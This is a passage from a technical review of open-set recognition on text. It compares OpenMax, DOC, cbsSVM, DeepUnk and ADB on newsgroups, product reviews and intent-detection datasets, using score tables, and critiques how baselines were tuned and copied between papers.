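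Fei and Liu measured how much the choice of classes matters for their method, cbsSVM. It represents each document by its similarity to the centre of a class and trains an SVM on those similarities, so the region it accepts is roughly a ball around the centre. In one experiment, they kept comp.windows.x, a group about a windowing system, as a known class and varied the only other known class. Each test included ten groups.

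| Second known class | F1 for comp.windows.x | F1 for unknown |
|---|---|---|
| comp.os.ms-windows.misc | 0.567 | 0.672 |
| comp.graphics | 0.525 | 0.643 |
| comp.sys.mac.hardware | 0.442 | 0.522 |
| misc.forsale | 0.389 | 0.334 |
| rec.autos | 0.367 | 0.277 |

Results are much better when the second known class is closely related to the first. Fei and Liu attribute this to the way cbsSVM sets the radius of the ball from the distance to the other known class, which leaves the ball too large when that class is distant. Making the Microsoft Windows group a known class also removes its messages from the unknown ones, but this explains only part of the difference. With about 280 test messages per group, the precision and recall figures imply that the classifier wrongly accepted roughly 840 messages as comp.windows.x when the second class was misc.forsale, and 340 when it was the Microsoft Windows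 group. Removing one group from the unknown messages can account for at most about 280 of that drop of 500.

EVM has a similar weakness. OpenMax's rejection rule doesn't, but the network it relies on might, because training a network only to tell computers from cars may not teach it how one computer group differs from another.

### An earlier Weibull method on text

Fei and Liu had already tried Weibull fitting on documents, using the W-SVM. They represented each document by its words and pairs of words for cbsSVM, and gave all the methods tf-idf weights, which count a word more if it is frequent in the document and rare elsewhere. They ran the W-SVM's binary classifiers with a linear kernel, which draws flat boundaries, and with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which can draw curved ones. The macro F1 scores were:

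| Test | Kernel | 25% known | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 10 classes | Linear | 0.603 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.702 |
| Amazon, 10 classes | RBF | 0.246 | 0.587 | 0.701 | 0.792 |
| Amazon, 50 classes | Linear | 0.488 | 0.545 | 0.549 | 0.559 |
| Amazon, 50 classes | RBF | 0.317 | 0.367 | 0.436 | 0.584 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 20 classes | Linear | 0.563 | 0.597 | 0.602 | 0.677 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 20 classes | RBF | 0.365 | 0.469 | 0.607 | 0.773 |

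With two known Amazon classes, the linear W-SVM scored 0.603, the best of the ten methods compared. The RBF version scored 0.246, lower than a classifier would score by rejecting every review. Fei and Liu tuned the RBF kernel by cross-validation on the training data, which contain only known classes, so the tuning did not favour good rejection. In all three tests, the RBF version overtook the linear one by the time every class was known.

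The Weibull fit is probably not the reason for the 0.603, since the 1-vs-set machine, which doesn't use a Weibull distribution, scored 0.592 in the same test. On ten newsgroups, two of them known, the 1-vs-set machine scored slightly higher than the linear W-SVM, at 0.678 against 0.666.

Fei and Liu also set the W-SVM's rejection threshold using the share of unknown classes in the test, which a working system would not know. They count the need for this information as a weakness of the method. Their own cbsSVM used a fixed threshold of 0.5 whenever there were unknown classes. It scored only 0.450 with two known Amazon classes, but with five it scored 0.715, compared with 0.694 for the W-SVM.

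### Prakhya and colleagues' ensemble

Prakhya and colleagues first tried a much simpler method than OpenMax. They represented each word as a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar words, then averaged the vectors in each document and compared the averages by cosine similarity. The similarities were too close together to separate known from unknown documents, so they turned to a convolutional neural network.

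The network starts from pretrained word2vec word vectors. It passes filters spanning three, four or five words over the text, 100 of each length, and keeps only the strongest response of each filter. From these 300 numbers it computes one logit per class. Prakhya and colleagues also tried two layers of filters, but closed-set accuracy was only about 75% with three classes and dropped further with more classes. They abandoned that version because they believed a network must first be good at recognising known classes.

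They changed the OpenMax calculation, starting with the first step after training. For each class, they find the 10 training documents closest to the centre and use the average distance to those 10 instead of the distance to the mean activation vector. They argue that this represents a class more accurately than a single mean when there are few classes, and that it reduces the influence of outliers.

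The change may matter less than it seems to, because all 10 documents lie near the same centre. If they are within a distance r of it, the average straight-line distance to them differs from the distance to the centre by at most r. The two measures should therefore be close for the outlying documents on which rejection depends. Using 10 documents also doesn't solve the problem of a class with two clusters, since all 10 lie near a single centre.

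Prakhya and colleagues ran the calculation with two distances. One is the mix of Euclidean and cosine distance that Bendale and Boult used. The other is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − y))

C is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each logit varies and how the logits vary together. If the logits vary independently, the formula divides each difference by that logit's standard deviation, much as GHOST does with features.

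For each class, libMR's FitHigh function then fits a Weibull curve to the distances, as in OpenMax. Prakhya and colleagues turn the result into an inclusion probability p_j, which falls as a document moves away from class j. They define

P(unknown) = 1 − (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N)

and reject a document if this is greater than the largest p_j.

The formula treats the inclusion probabilities as if they were shares of a whole, but each comes from a separate Weibull fit and nothing keeps their sum below 1. Some invented values illustrate what can go wrong:

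| Inclusion probabilities | Sum | P(unknown) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 and 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Reject |
| 0.45 and 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Accept |
| 0.90 and 0.80 | 1.70 | −0.70 | Accept |
| 0.07 for each of 15 classes | 1.05 | −0.05 | Accept |

A message that fits both the PC and the Mac hardware groups well could produce the third row, with a "probability" of −0.70, and accepting it would probably be right. The fourth row is more worrying, because the document is an outlier for all 15 classes and the rule still accepts it. With two known classes and the same 0.07 for each, P(unknown) would be 0.86. The rule therefore becomes less likely to reject a document as the number of known classes grows, even if the document fits no class better than before.

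OpenMax treats ambiguity in the opposite way. In the animal example, high logits for several classes raised the unknown class's score, whereas here a moderate fit to a second class lowers it.

Prakhya and colleagues kept the activation vector, a distance from each class centre, and one Weibull fit per class. They dropped the restriction to correctly classified training examples, the rank weights and α, the revision of the logits, the transfer of score to an unknown class, and the final softmax with its threshold. Their method is closer to the simple rule based on the Weibull probability alone, which Bendale and Boult considered but did not adopt.

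The simpler rule is safer in one respect, because it avoids the failure that negative logits can cause in OpenMax. When a document is far enough from every class, all the inclusion probabilities approach 0 and P(unknown) approaches 1. The size and sign of the logits have no separate effect.

### What the ensemble scored

The final classifier combines three votes. Two come from the Weibull calculation, run once with each distance, and the third comes from an isolation forest, an outlier detector that splits the data at random points until each example is alone. Outliers usually take fewer splits to isolate. If all three votes differ, the classifier uses the one based on the Euclidean-cosine distance.

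The strongest earlier rival in the tables is the nearest centroid class method (NCC), which Doan and Kalita had published earlier in 2017. It represents a class by several dense regions and their centres. The F-scores were:

| Test | Method | 25% known | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 10 classes | Ensemble | 0.797 | 0.753 | 0.727 | 0.821 |
| Amazon, 10 classes | NCC | 0.61 | 0.714 | 0.781 | 0.854 |
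| Amazon, 20 classes | Ensemble | 0.648 | 0.603 | 0.663 | 0.793 |
| Amazon, 20 classes | NCC | 0.606 | 0.657 | 0.702 | 0.78 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 10 classes | Ensemble | 0.719 | 0.747 | 0.738 | 0.864 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 10 classes | NCC | 0.652 | 0.781 | 0.818 | 0.878 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 20 classes | Ensemble | 0.668 | 0.686 | 0.685 | 0.787 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 20 classes | NCC | 0.635 | 0.723 | 0.735 | 0.884 |

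The ensemble is ahead in all four tests at 25% and behind in all four at 75%. This could be because the summed probabilities made it reject too few documents when many classes were known, but Prakhya and colleagues didn't report how many it rejected. The network may instead have been worse than the other methods at telling many classes apart. It also trails NCC in three of the four closed-set tests.

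Only one of the leads at 25% is large, the 0.187 on ten Amazon classes. The others are between 0.03 and 0.07. Prakhya and colleagues copied all the rival scores from earlier papers instead of running the methods themselves, and they averaged over five random choices of classes, while Fei and Liu had used ten. Different random choices could easily affect the scores. In Fei and Liu's experiment with comp.windows.x, changing one of the two known classes changed the F1 for the unknown class by almost 0.4. The scores may also measure slightly different things, because Prakhya and colleagues' definitions of errors leave out documents assigned to the wrong known class.

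They also ran smaller tests on the Amazon reviews. With two known classes, the F-score was 0.802 when the test contained three classes in all, 0.824 with four and 0.808 with five. With three known classes, it was 0.725 when the test contained four classes and 0.763 with five. Prakhya and colleagues say that their method handles small sets of classes more consistently than earlier methods, but they didn't run any other method in these tests.

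Prakhya and colleagues don't show how much the Weibull fit contributed. The two Weibull votes outvote the isolation forest whenever they agree, and the researchers observed that the two distances perform nearly the same, so the Weibull part probably makes most of the decisions. They give no scores for either Weibull vote alone or for the forest alone. They also give none for a plain threshold on the same network's softmax probabilities, which might have done just as well.

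### How DOC rejects a document

Shu and colleagues published DOC, short for deep open classification, a few months before the ensemble. It also uses a convolutional network on ready-made word vectors, but it changes how the network learns. In place of softmax, DOC gives each known class its own sigmoid function:

p_i = 1/(1 + e^(−d_i))

where d_i is the logit for class i. During training, each sigmoid learns to answer yes to documents of its own class and no to those of all the other known classes. This arrangement is called one-vs-rest. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so they can all be low at once.

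Sigmoid outputs also depend on the absolute level of the logits. Adding 5 to every logit would raise the output for a logit of −2 from 0.12 to 0.95. Training with sigmoids therefore fixes the constant added to all the logits, which softmax training leaves free and which partly determines OpenMax's result.

A basic version of DOC rejects a document when every sigmoid is below 0.5. The full version sets a separate threshold for each class in three steps:

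1. Take the probabilities that the network gives to the class's own training documents. Most are just below 1.
2. Add a mirror image of each on the other side of 1, so that 0.95 gains a partner at 1.05, and compute the standard deviation σ_i of the whole set around 1.
3. Set the threshold at t_i = max(0.5, 1 − 3σ_i).

Suppose a class had only four training documents, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90. Then σ is about 0.058 and the threshold is about 0.83. The basic version would accept a new document with a highest probability of 0.7, but this version would reject it. If σ exceeds one sixth, the threshold stays at 0.5.

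The mirroring lets Shu and colleagues treat the probabilities as half of a Gaussian bell curve. Sigmoid outputs probably don't follow one closely, but the method needs only a rough measure of spread. Like OpenMax, DOC uses the training data to set a separate boundary for each class, but it draws on all the examples rather than the most extreme ones and does not use extreme value theory.

Shu and colleagues present the higher thresholds as a way to reduce open space risk. The thresholds shrink the accepted region but leave it infinite. A threshold of 0.83 corresponds to a logit of about 1.6, and DOC accepts any document with a logit above that, however extreme. OpenMax at least checks whether a logit is unusually high for its class. Fooling inputs might therefore be a problem for DOC, but the experiments didn't include any.

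### OpenMax as DOC's rival

Shu and colleagues took Bendale and Boult's released OpenMax code and applied it to a convolutional text network with a softmax output. They tested it on all 20 newsgroups and all 50 types of product, with ten random choices of known classes. The macro F1 scores, here as fractions, were:

| Collection | Method | 25% known | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | cbsSVM | 0.593 | 0.701 | 0.720 | 0.852 |
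| 20 Newsgroups | OpenMax | 0.357 | 0.599 | 0.762 | 0.919 |
| 20 Newsgroups | DOC, threshold 0.5 | 0.759 | 0.840 | 0.874 | 0.926 |
| 20 Newsgroups | DOC | 0.823 | 0.852 | 0.862 | 0.926 |
| Amazon reviews | cbsSVM | 0.557 | 0.615 | 0.586 | 0.634 |
| Amazon reviews | OpenMax | 0.416 | 0.570 | 0.642 | 0.692 |
| Amazon reviews | DOC, threshold 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.636 | 0.662 | 0.698 |
| Amazon reviews | DOC | 0.612 | 0.648 | 0.666 | 0.698 |

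The OpenMax figures at 100% are plain softmax results, because Shu and colleagues used softmax when there was nothing to reject. The cbsSVM figures come from Fei and Liu.

DOC scores higher than OpenMax at every ratio. The gap is 0.466 on the newsgroups at 25% but only 0.024 on the reviews at 75%. The closed-set scores differ by less than 0.01 on both collections, so the large gaps must come from rejection rather than from one network classifying documents much better.

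On the newsgroups, OpenMax did hardly any better than a classifier that never rejects. With perfect accuracy on known classes, such a classifier would score about 0.33, 0.61 and 0.80 at the three ratios, and OpenMax scored 0.357, 0.599 and 0.762. At 25%, a classifier could score 0.36 by rejecting just 5% of the unknown messages and none of the known ones, or about 0.38 by rejecting half of all messages at random. The score alone therefore can't establish whether OpenMax rejected too few messages or rejected them almost at random, but in either case it barely separated known from unknown messages at that ratio.

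OpenMax seems to have done better on the reviews. At 25%, a network that labelled every known review correctly but never rejected any would score about 0.36. OpenMax reached 0.416, even though the network's closed-set score on all 50 classes was only 0.692. OpenMax must therefore have rejected a fair number of unknown reviews, though cbsSVM did so more successfully.

The settings could explain part of the poor result. Shu and colleagues ran OpenMax with its default values and mention only one of them, a tail size of 20. Bendale and Boult had chosen that value for ImageNet by tuning the method with a sample of images from unknown classes. In their experiments, larger tails made OpenMax reject more images from both unknown and known classes. That could be a good trade when three quarters of the test documents are unknown. Bendale and Boult's preferred α of 10 also can't have applied literally,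 since 5 known newsgroups give only 5 logits to revise.

Shu and colleagues would probably defend leaving OpenMax untuned, since one of their objections to it is that tuning requires examples from unknown classes, which people often don't have. They removed the unknown classes from their own validation data, and DOC's factor of 3 standard deviations is a conventional choice that needs no such examples. The experiment is a fair comparison of the two methods without tuning, but it is weaker evidence of what OpenMax could do on documents if tuned for the task.

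Their other objection is that OpenMax relies on the assumption that an input with nearly equal logits is more likely to be unknown, when it may just be hard to classify. Bendale and Boult's paper doesn't state this assumption, and OpenMax relies mainly on distance. But its formula does behave this way to some extent, as the animal classifier did when three logits were close together. On newsgroups with overlapping subjects, that could lead it to reject ordinary messages from known classes.

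Replacing softmax and OpenMax with the basic version of DOC, which uses sigmoids and a fixed threshold, raised the newsgroup score at 25% by 0.402, and the Gaussian thresholds added another 0.064. On the reviews, the two gains were 0.095 and 0.101. At 75%, the Gaussian thresholds slightly lowered the newsgroup score. Most of the gain on the newsgroups therefore came with the change in training, which OpenMax can't make because it is added to a finished network. Shu and colleagues didn't try OpenMax's distances on the sigmoid network or per-class thresholds on the softmax one, so the comparison doesn't show whether a Weibull fit sets a worse boundary than a Gaussian.

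### The two studies side by side

The studies are most comparable in the test on all 20 newsgroups. At 25%, the ensemble scored 0.668, while Shu and colleagues got 0.357 from OpenMax. The ensemble's score is about twice what a classifier that never rejects would get, so it must have rejected many unknown messages correctly. At 75%, OpenMax scored higher, with 0.762 against the ensemble's 0.685.

The Weibull fits are much the same in both methods, so they are unlikely to explain the difference at 25%. The methods differ in how they use the fits. The ensemble rejects a message when its inclusion probabilities are low, and with only 5 known classes it has few probabilities to add up. OpenMax has to move enough score to the unknown class for that class to win the softmax, which depends on the logits as well as the distances. The isolation forest and the Mahalanobis distance may also have helped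 the ensemble.

With all 20 groups known, the ensemble scored 0.787, while Shu and colleagues' softmax network scored 0.919. Either Prakhya and colleagues' network was less accurate, or the ensemble still rejected messages when every class was known. Either problem would also lower the ensemble's score when only 75% of the groups were known.

DOC is well ahead of the ensemble at every ratio on this test, by 0.155 at 25% and 0.177 at 75%, although the two papers used different random choices of classes. It also needs no distances, class centres or tail size. Later researchers working on shorter texts, such as users' requests to software assistants, used DOC and OpenMax as baselines.

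## User requests, where OpenMax became a standard baseline

Voice assistants and customer-service chatbots sort each request by its intent, or what the user wants done. A system that books flights and restaurant tables has two known intents, and it should flag "What time is it now?" as belonging to neither. This task, called open intent detection, is open-set recognition applied to short requests, with each intent as a class.

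The OpenMax scores usually cited for this task come from a table in *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary* (2020). Zhang, Xu and Lin tested OpenMax alongside MSP, DOC and two methods designed for intents, and later researchers copied their figures. OpenMax was more accurate than MSP in every test but usually scored below the newer methods. When few intents were known, it classified a large share of the unknown requests as known intents.

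### The requests and the test

BANKING contains 13,083 questions from bank customers. CLINC contains 22,500 requests on many subjects, plus 1,200 that fit none of its intents.

| | BANKING | CLINC |
|---|---|---|
| Intents | 77 | 150 |
| Training requests | 9,003 | 15,000 |
| Average per intent in training | 117 | 100 |
| Test requests | 3,080 | 5,700 |
| Average per intent in the test | 40 | 30 |
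| Average length in words | 12 | 8 |

The CLINC averages assume that all 1,200 requests without an intent are in the test set, because the totals don't add up otherwise.

BANKING's intents can be very similar to each other. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Classify Open Intent via Soft Labeling and Manifold Mixup*, give an example in which "What ATMs can I use this card?" belongs to a known intent and "Where can I use this card?" does not. The two requests share a subject and most of their words. CLINC covers ten domains, so many of its unknown requests should be easier to spot.

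Zhang and colleagues followed the design Fei and Liu had introduced for documents, with 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents known and each score averaged over ten runs. With 25% of the intents known, about 75% of the test requests in BANKING and 80% of those in CLINC are unknown. With 75% of the intents known, these shares fall to about 25% and 41%.

All the methods in the table use BERT, a 12-layer language model pretrained on a large amount of text. BERT turns each word of a request into a list of numbers. Zhang and colleagues averaged these lists and passed the result through one more layer to get a feature vector for the request. They trained only BERT's last layer and the layers they added, which saved time and gave better results.

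For OpenMax, they trained an ordinary softmax classifier on the known intents and then applied the Weibull calculation. They say they fitted a Weibull distribution to the logits, the common misdescription of the method. But they also mention the class centres that OpenMax computes from correctly classified examples, so they probably fitted the curves to distances from those centres. They used default settings because they had no unknown requests to tune with.

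### The scores

Each cell gives accuracy and then macro F1, both in percent:

| Dataset and share known | MSP | DOC | OpenMax | DeepUnk | ADB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING, 25% | 43.67 / 50.09 | 56.99 / 58.03 | 49.94 / 54.14 | 64.21 / 61.36 | 78.85 / 71.62 |
| BANKING, 50% | 59.73 / 71.18 | 64.81 / 73.12 | 65.31 / 74.24 | 72.73 / 77.53 | 78.86 / 80.90 |
| BANKING, 75% | 75.89 / 83.60 | 76.77 / 83.34 | 77.45 / 84.07 | 78.52 / 84.31 | 81.08 / 85.96 |
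| CLINC, 25% | 47.02 / 47.62 | 74.97 / 66.37 | 68.50 / 61.99 | 81.43 / 71.16 | 87.59 / 77.19 |
| CLINC, 50% | 62.96 / 70.41 | 77.16 / 78.26 | 80.11 / 80.56 | 83.35 / 82.16 | 86.54 / 85.05 |
| CLINC, 75% | 74.07 / 82.38 | 78.73 / 83.59 | 76.80 / 73.16 | 83.71 / 86.23 | 86.32 / 88.53 |

DeepUnk and ADB are the two methods designed for intents. ADB, Zhang and colleagues' own method, ranks first in every row. OpenMax is always more accurate than MSP, but MSP used a fixed threshold of 0.5. A well-trained classifier often gives unknown inputs a much higher probability than that, so a stricter threshold might have narrowed the gap.

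At 25%, OpenMax's accuracy is lower than a system would get by rejecting every request, which is about 75% on BANKING and 80% on CLINC. Such a system would be useless, and its macro F1 would be below 5%, but the comparison suggests where OpenMax went wrong. Zhang and colleagues also give the F1 for the unknown class alone, which was 51.32% for OpenMax on BANKING. Together with the accuracy, this implies that OpenMax labelled about 95% of the known requests correctly but rejected only about 35% of the unknown ones. By the same calculation, ADB rejected about 75% of them and still labelled at least 85% of the known requests correctly. (These are estimates, because they treat an average over ten runs as if it were a single run.)

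OpenMax did better on CLINC, where it rejected about 61% of the unknown requests at the same ratio. It did worse on a third dataset, of technical question titles from the programmers' website Stack Overflow, where it rejected only about 22%. Its accuracy there was 40.28%, compared with 86.72% for ADB.

The default tail size of 20 distances may partly explain these differences. It covers at least 20% of a CLINC class, about 17% of an average BANKING class, and about 3% of a Stack Overflow class, which has 600 training examples. Bendale and Boult found that larger tails make OpenMax reject more inputs, and the rejection rates here are also higher where the tail covers more of the class. However, the datasets also differ in subject, number of classes and wording, so three results can't establish the cause.

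### Why OpenMax's score falls on CLINC

OpenMax's macro F1 on CLINC rises from 61.99% to 80.56% as the share of known intents goes from 25% to 50%, then falls to 73.16% at 75%. No other method in the table does this. Splitting the score into F1 for the unknown class and average F1 for the known classes helps to locate the problem:

| Method on CLINC | Unknown, 50% known | Unknown, 75% known | Known, 50% known | Known, 75% known |
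|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 57.62 | 59.08 | 70.58 | 82.59 |
| DOC | 79.00 | 72.87 | 78.25 | 83.69 |
| OpenMax | 81.89 | 76.35 | 80.54 | 73.13 |
| DeepUnk | 85.85 | 81.15 | 82.11 | 86.27 |
| ADB | 88.65 | 83.92 | 85.00 | 88.58 |

OpenMax's drop of 5.5 points for the unknown class is ordinary, since DOC, DeepUnk and ADB lose between 4.7 and 6.1. But OpenMax is unusual in losing 7.4 points for known intents, where every other method gains.

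The scores imply that OpenMax labelled 89% to 97% of the known requests correctly when half the intents were known, but only 67% to 87% when three quarters were. With three quarters known, MSP labelled about 95% correctly using the same kind of network. The network could therefore recognise the known intents, and OpenMax's adjustment of the logits must have turned many correct answers into wrong labels or rejections.

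Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this fall. They do say that OpenMax gets worse when they remove part of each intent's training data, because the class centres become unreliable. That explanation doesn't obviously apply here, since each CLINC intent has about 100 training requests whatever the share of known intents.

In *Deep Unknown Intent Detection with Margin Loss*, Lin and Xu (2019) found a similar pattern in requests about air travel, where several methods became much worse at detecting unknown requests when more of the intents were known. They suggest a different explanation, that the intents in this dataset are so similar that unknown requests easily overlap with known ones. Such overlap could explain why most methods lose a few points on CLINC's unknown class, but not why OpenMax alone got worse on the known classes. Lin and Xu didn't test OpenMax.

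The remaining explanations are conjecture. One is that OpenMax revised more logits (a larger α) as the number of known intents grew, which can raise the unknown class's score even for a typical known request. Zhang and colleagues don't report their α. If they fixed it at 10, as Bendale and Boult preferred, this explanation fails. If they increased it with the number of classes, the problem would have to start above 75 known intents, because OpenMax still did well with 75 on CLINC and 58 on BANKING.

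Another possible explanation is that networks trained on about 112 intents may have settled at a different general level of logits from those trained on 75, since softmax training does not fix that level. Testing either explanation would require the value of α, the logits and a count of the known requests that OpenMax rejected.

### DeepUnk: comparing a request with its neighbours

DeepUnk, which Lin and Xu introduced in 2019, replaces both the training method and the Weibull tail. It trains with a margin loss, which requires the correct class to score higher than the others by a set amount. The network scales feature vectors and class weights to length 1, so that each logit depends only on the angle between them. It then subtracts a margin of 0.35 from the cosine for the correct class and multiplies all the cosines by 30 before applying softmax. Suppose the cosine is 0.7 for the correct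 intent and 0.5 for its only rival. Without the margin, softmax on the multiplied values would give the correct intent a probability of 0.998, leaving almost nothing to improve. The margin lowers the correct intent's cosine to 0.35, and its probability drops to 0.01. Training therefore keeps pulling requests with the same intent closer together.

For rejection, DeepUnk uses the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares how crowded the training data are around a request with how crowded they are around its nearest neighbours:

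LOF(A) = average over the k nearest neighbours B of density(B)/density(A)

The density is the inverse of a point's average distance to its own neighbours, with a correction for very short distances. A typical member of a class has an LOF near 1. If a request's density is 0.5 and its neighbours' average density is 2, its LOF is 4, which marks it as an outlier. Unlike OpenMax, LOF doesn't require a class to form a single cluster around its average, but the system has to store the training examples and search them for neighbours.

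Lin and Xu tested the method on SNIPS, a set of voice-assistant requests with seven intents, and on ATIS, the air-travel dataset. With half the SNIPS intents known, DeepUnk's F1 for the unknown class was 84.1%, compared with 67.9% for DOC. LOF with ordinary softmax training reached 69.4%, so most of the gain came from the margin loss. On CLINC, however, LOF was slightly more accurate than DeepUnk at all three ratios when Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022) ran it as a separate baseline in *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection*.

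### ADB: learning a radius for each intent

ADB (adaptive decision boundary) draws a ball around the average feature vector of each intent. It rejects a request that lies outside every ball and otherwise assigns it to the nearest centre. Like OpenMax, it measures distance from a class average, but it uses the 768-number feature vector instead of the logits. It has no tail size or α and doesn't transfer any score to an unknown class. The region it accepts is always bounded, so large or negative logits can't cause the failures they cause in OpenMax.

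The system learns the radius Δ of each ball after it has trained the classifier. The loss has one term for training requests outside the ball and another for those inside, which together amount to

L = (1/N) Σ |d_i − Δ|

where d_i is the distance from request i to the centre of its own intent, and Δ is the radius for that intent. Requests outside the ball push the radius out, and requests inside pull it in. Zhang and colleagues see this as a balance between accepting known requests and limiting open space risk. Where OpenMax looks only at the most extreme distances, ADB uses all of them.

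Taken literally, this loss should make the boundary far too tight. The average absolute difference is smallest when Δ is the median distance, so half of each intent's training requests would fall outside their own ball. Yet ADB's scores on CLINC at 75% imply that it labelled at least 86% of the known test requests correctly. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this discrepancy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, may explain it. If dropout was active while the system learned the radii, it would have lengthened the distances, leaving the balls wide enough for most requests once it was turned off.

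Zhang and colleagues also tried enlarging and shrinking the learned balls at test time, and found that the learned size worked best. In their 2022 tests of a refined version called DA-ADB, however, a radius 25% larger was slightly better when three quarters of the intents were known. The loss doesn't account for how common unknown requests will be, so the same radius is unlikely to suit every mix of known and unknown requests.

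### The objection that OpenMax needs unknown examples

Like Shu and colleagues, Lin and Xu (2020) object in *A Post-processing Method for Detecting Unknown Intent of Dialogue System* that tuning OpenMax requires examples from unknown classes. Zhang and colleagues make the same objection.

The objection is a fair criticism of the original experiment, but the calculation doesn't need unknown examples. A developer could also hold out some known intents during tuning and treat them as unknown, although this would require training extra networks.

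Lin and Xu designed their own method to avoid the problem. It first softens the softmax probabilities, dividing all the logits by a number chosen so that the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy on known requests. It then sets a threshold for each intent at two standard deviations below the average probability, but never below 0.5, and combines the result with LOF. They measured LOF on a hidden layer of the network because earlier research had suggested that hidden layers contain more information about meaning than logits do.

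They did not run OpenMax. One reason they give for omitting older baselines is that Shu and colleagues had already shown DOC to be better. That result came from newsgroup messages and product reviews, and it did not hold reliably on other data. In Zhang and colleagues' table, OpenMax is more accurate than DOC in five of the nine comparisons, counting those on Stack Overflow.

Lin and Xu applied DOC's thresholds to an ordinary softmax network, a comparison missing from Shu and colleagues' study. With a quarter of the intents known, this network's F1 for the unknown class was 72.8% on SNIPS, compared with 72.5% for DOC itself, and 63.6% on ATIS, compared with 61.6%. DOC's strength may therefore lie more in its thresholds than in its sigmoid outputs. If so, a user can get much of DOC's benefit by adding per-class thresholds to a trained network, which is also how OpenMax is applied. On the newsgroups,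 however, most of the gain came from replacing softmax and OpenMax with sigmoids and a fixed threshold, so the source of DOC's advantage seems to depend on the data.

### What a copied baseline can show

Cheng and colleagues say they took all their baseline scores on BANKING and CLINC from Zhang and colleagues. Their method trains a classifier with an extra class for unknown requests, using mixtures of known requests as examples of that class, much as G-OpenMax did with images. It reached 91.25% accuracy on CLINC with a quarter of the intents known, against 68.50% for OpenMax. They also tested on SNIPS and ATIS, but left the OpenMax entries blank because the earlier table had no figures for those datasets.

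Copying scores makes sense when the data and the protocol are the same, since it saves computing time and avoids reimplementation mistakes. But a score that appears in several papers still comes from one experiment, with one implementation and one group of settings. The copied scores also lack a measure of spread, while Cheng and colleagues report standard deviations for their own method.

We can get some idea of how much the implementation matters, because Zhang and colleagues ran the baselines again for their 2022 paper. By then they had released *TEXTOIR* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021), a software platform that includes OpenMax and provides common code for preparing data, training and evaluation. The table compares accuracy in the two runs with 25% of the intents known:

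| Method | BANKING, 2020 | BANKING, 2022 | CLINC, 2020 | CLINC, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 43.67 | 42.19 | 47.02 | 53.38 |
| DOC | 56.99 | 70.31 | 74.97 | 86.08 |
| OpenMax | 49.94 | 47.76 | 68.50 | 70.27 |
| DeepUnk | 64.21 | 70.68 | 81.43 | 87.18 |
| ADB | 78.85 | 79.33 | 87.59 | 88.30 |

DOC gained 13 points on BANKING and 11 on CLINC from 2020 to 2022, although the datasets, the type of network and the research group were the same. The 2022 paper doesn't explain the change. With the new scores, DOC is more accurate than OpenMax in all nine comparisons, up from four. Reusing the 2020 scores would make DOC look much weaker than the same group later found it to be.

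OpenMax's scores barely changed, which gives some reassurance that its 2020 figures were not an accident. Macro F1 on CLINC fell again, from 79.86% with 50% of classes known to 71.17% with 75% known. But this isn't independent confirmation, because both runs used default settings and came from the same group, which may have reused the OpenMax code. An error or an unsuitable setting could have caused the fall both times.

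Given how far DOC's scores moved, a difference of a few points from a copied baseline is weak evidence. OpenMax trails ADB by only 3.6 points of accuracy on BANKING with 75% of the intents known, and modest tuning might close that gap. At 25%, the gaps of 29 points on BANKING and 19 on CLINC are larger than any change in the table. In the 2022 run, Zhang and colleagues also tested the differences statistically, and DA-ADB was significantly better than OpenMax on every dataset and at every ratio. These results support ranking ADB's family above OpenMax with its default settings, but a tuned OpenMax might score higher.

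### Newer tests and larger language models

Researchers still use CLINC, but some now build their tests differently. In *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026) used CLINC with four other text collections, covering news, encyclopedia entries, questions and answers, and authorship. They kept BERT frozen and represented each known class by a prototype, a single typical vector. Their system accepts an input if its cosine similarity to the nearest prototype is above a threshold.

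Zhang and colleagues varied the share of known classes and gave MSP one fixed threshold. Erlygin and colleagues test each text collection at five thresholds, which accept between 10% and 50% of unknown inputs. They also separate three kinds of error: accepting an unknown input, rejecting a known one, and giving a known input the wrong label. This test on CLINC could have shown directly whether OpenMax was rejecting known requests or mislabeling them when 75% of classes were known.

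The study discusses OpenMax as earlier work but does not test it. Its experiments compare how well different scores predict a finished system's mistakes, without changing the system's decisions. OpenMax changes those decisions, so it would not fit in easily, and its absence isn't a sign that it performed badly. Plain MSP predicted mistakes well on CLINC when the system let through 10% of unknown inputs. It scored 0.68 on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.71 for the study's own method.

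The OpenMax scores in this section all come from BERT, which is small compared with recent language models. A larger model might represent "Where can I use this card?" and "What ATMs can I use this card?" more distinctly, which would help any method based on distance. But it could also give an unknown request much the same logits as a known one, and then OpenMax would still fail. OpenMax also needs a fixed list of logits with one entry per intent, which a language model that generates its answer as text doesn't produce. Developers would have to add a classification layer and train it on the known intents before they could fit any Weibull curves.

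## Sound, body signals, malware and network traffic

OpenMax works on a network's logits rather than its input, so the same calculation works for sound, radio signals and photographs. In two experiments, one on sound and one on radio signals, it did about as well as a plain threshold on the same network. On recordings of urban sounds, OpenMax had a slightly higher AUROC than maximum softmax probability (MSP) but made worse decisions. On Wi-Fi signals, the accuracy of OpenMax and the threshold differed by at most 1.3 percentage points at any location.

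Such data also vary with the person, place or device they come from. A system may therefore reject an example of a known class because it comes from an unfamiliar person, or seem to detect a new class when only the device is new.

### Acoustic scenes

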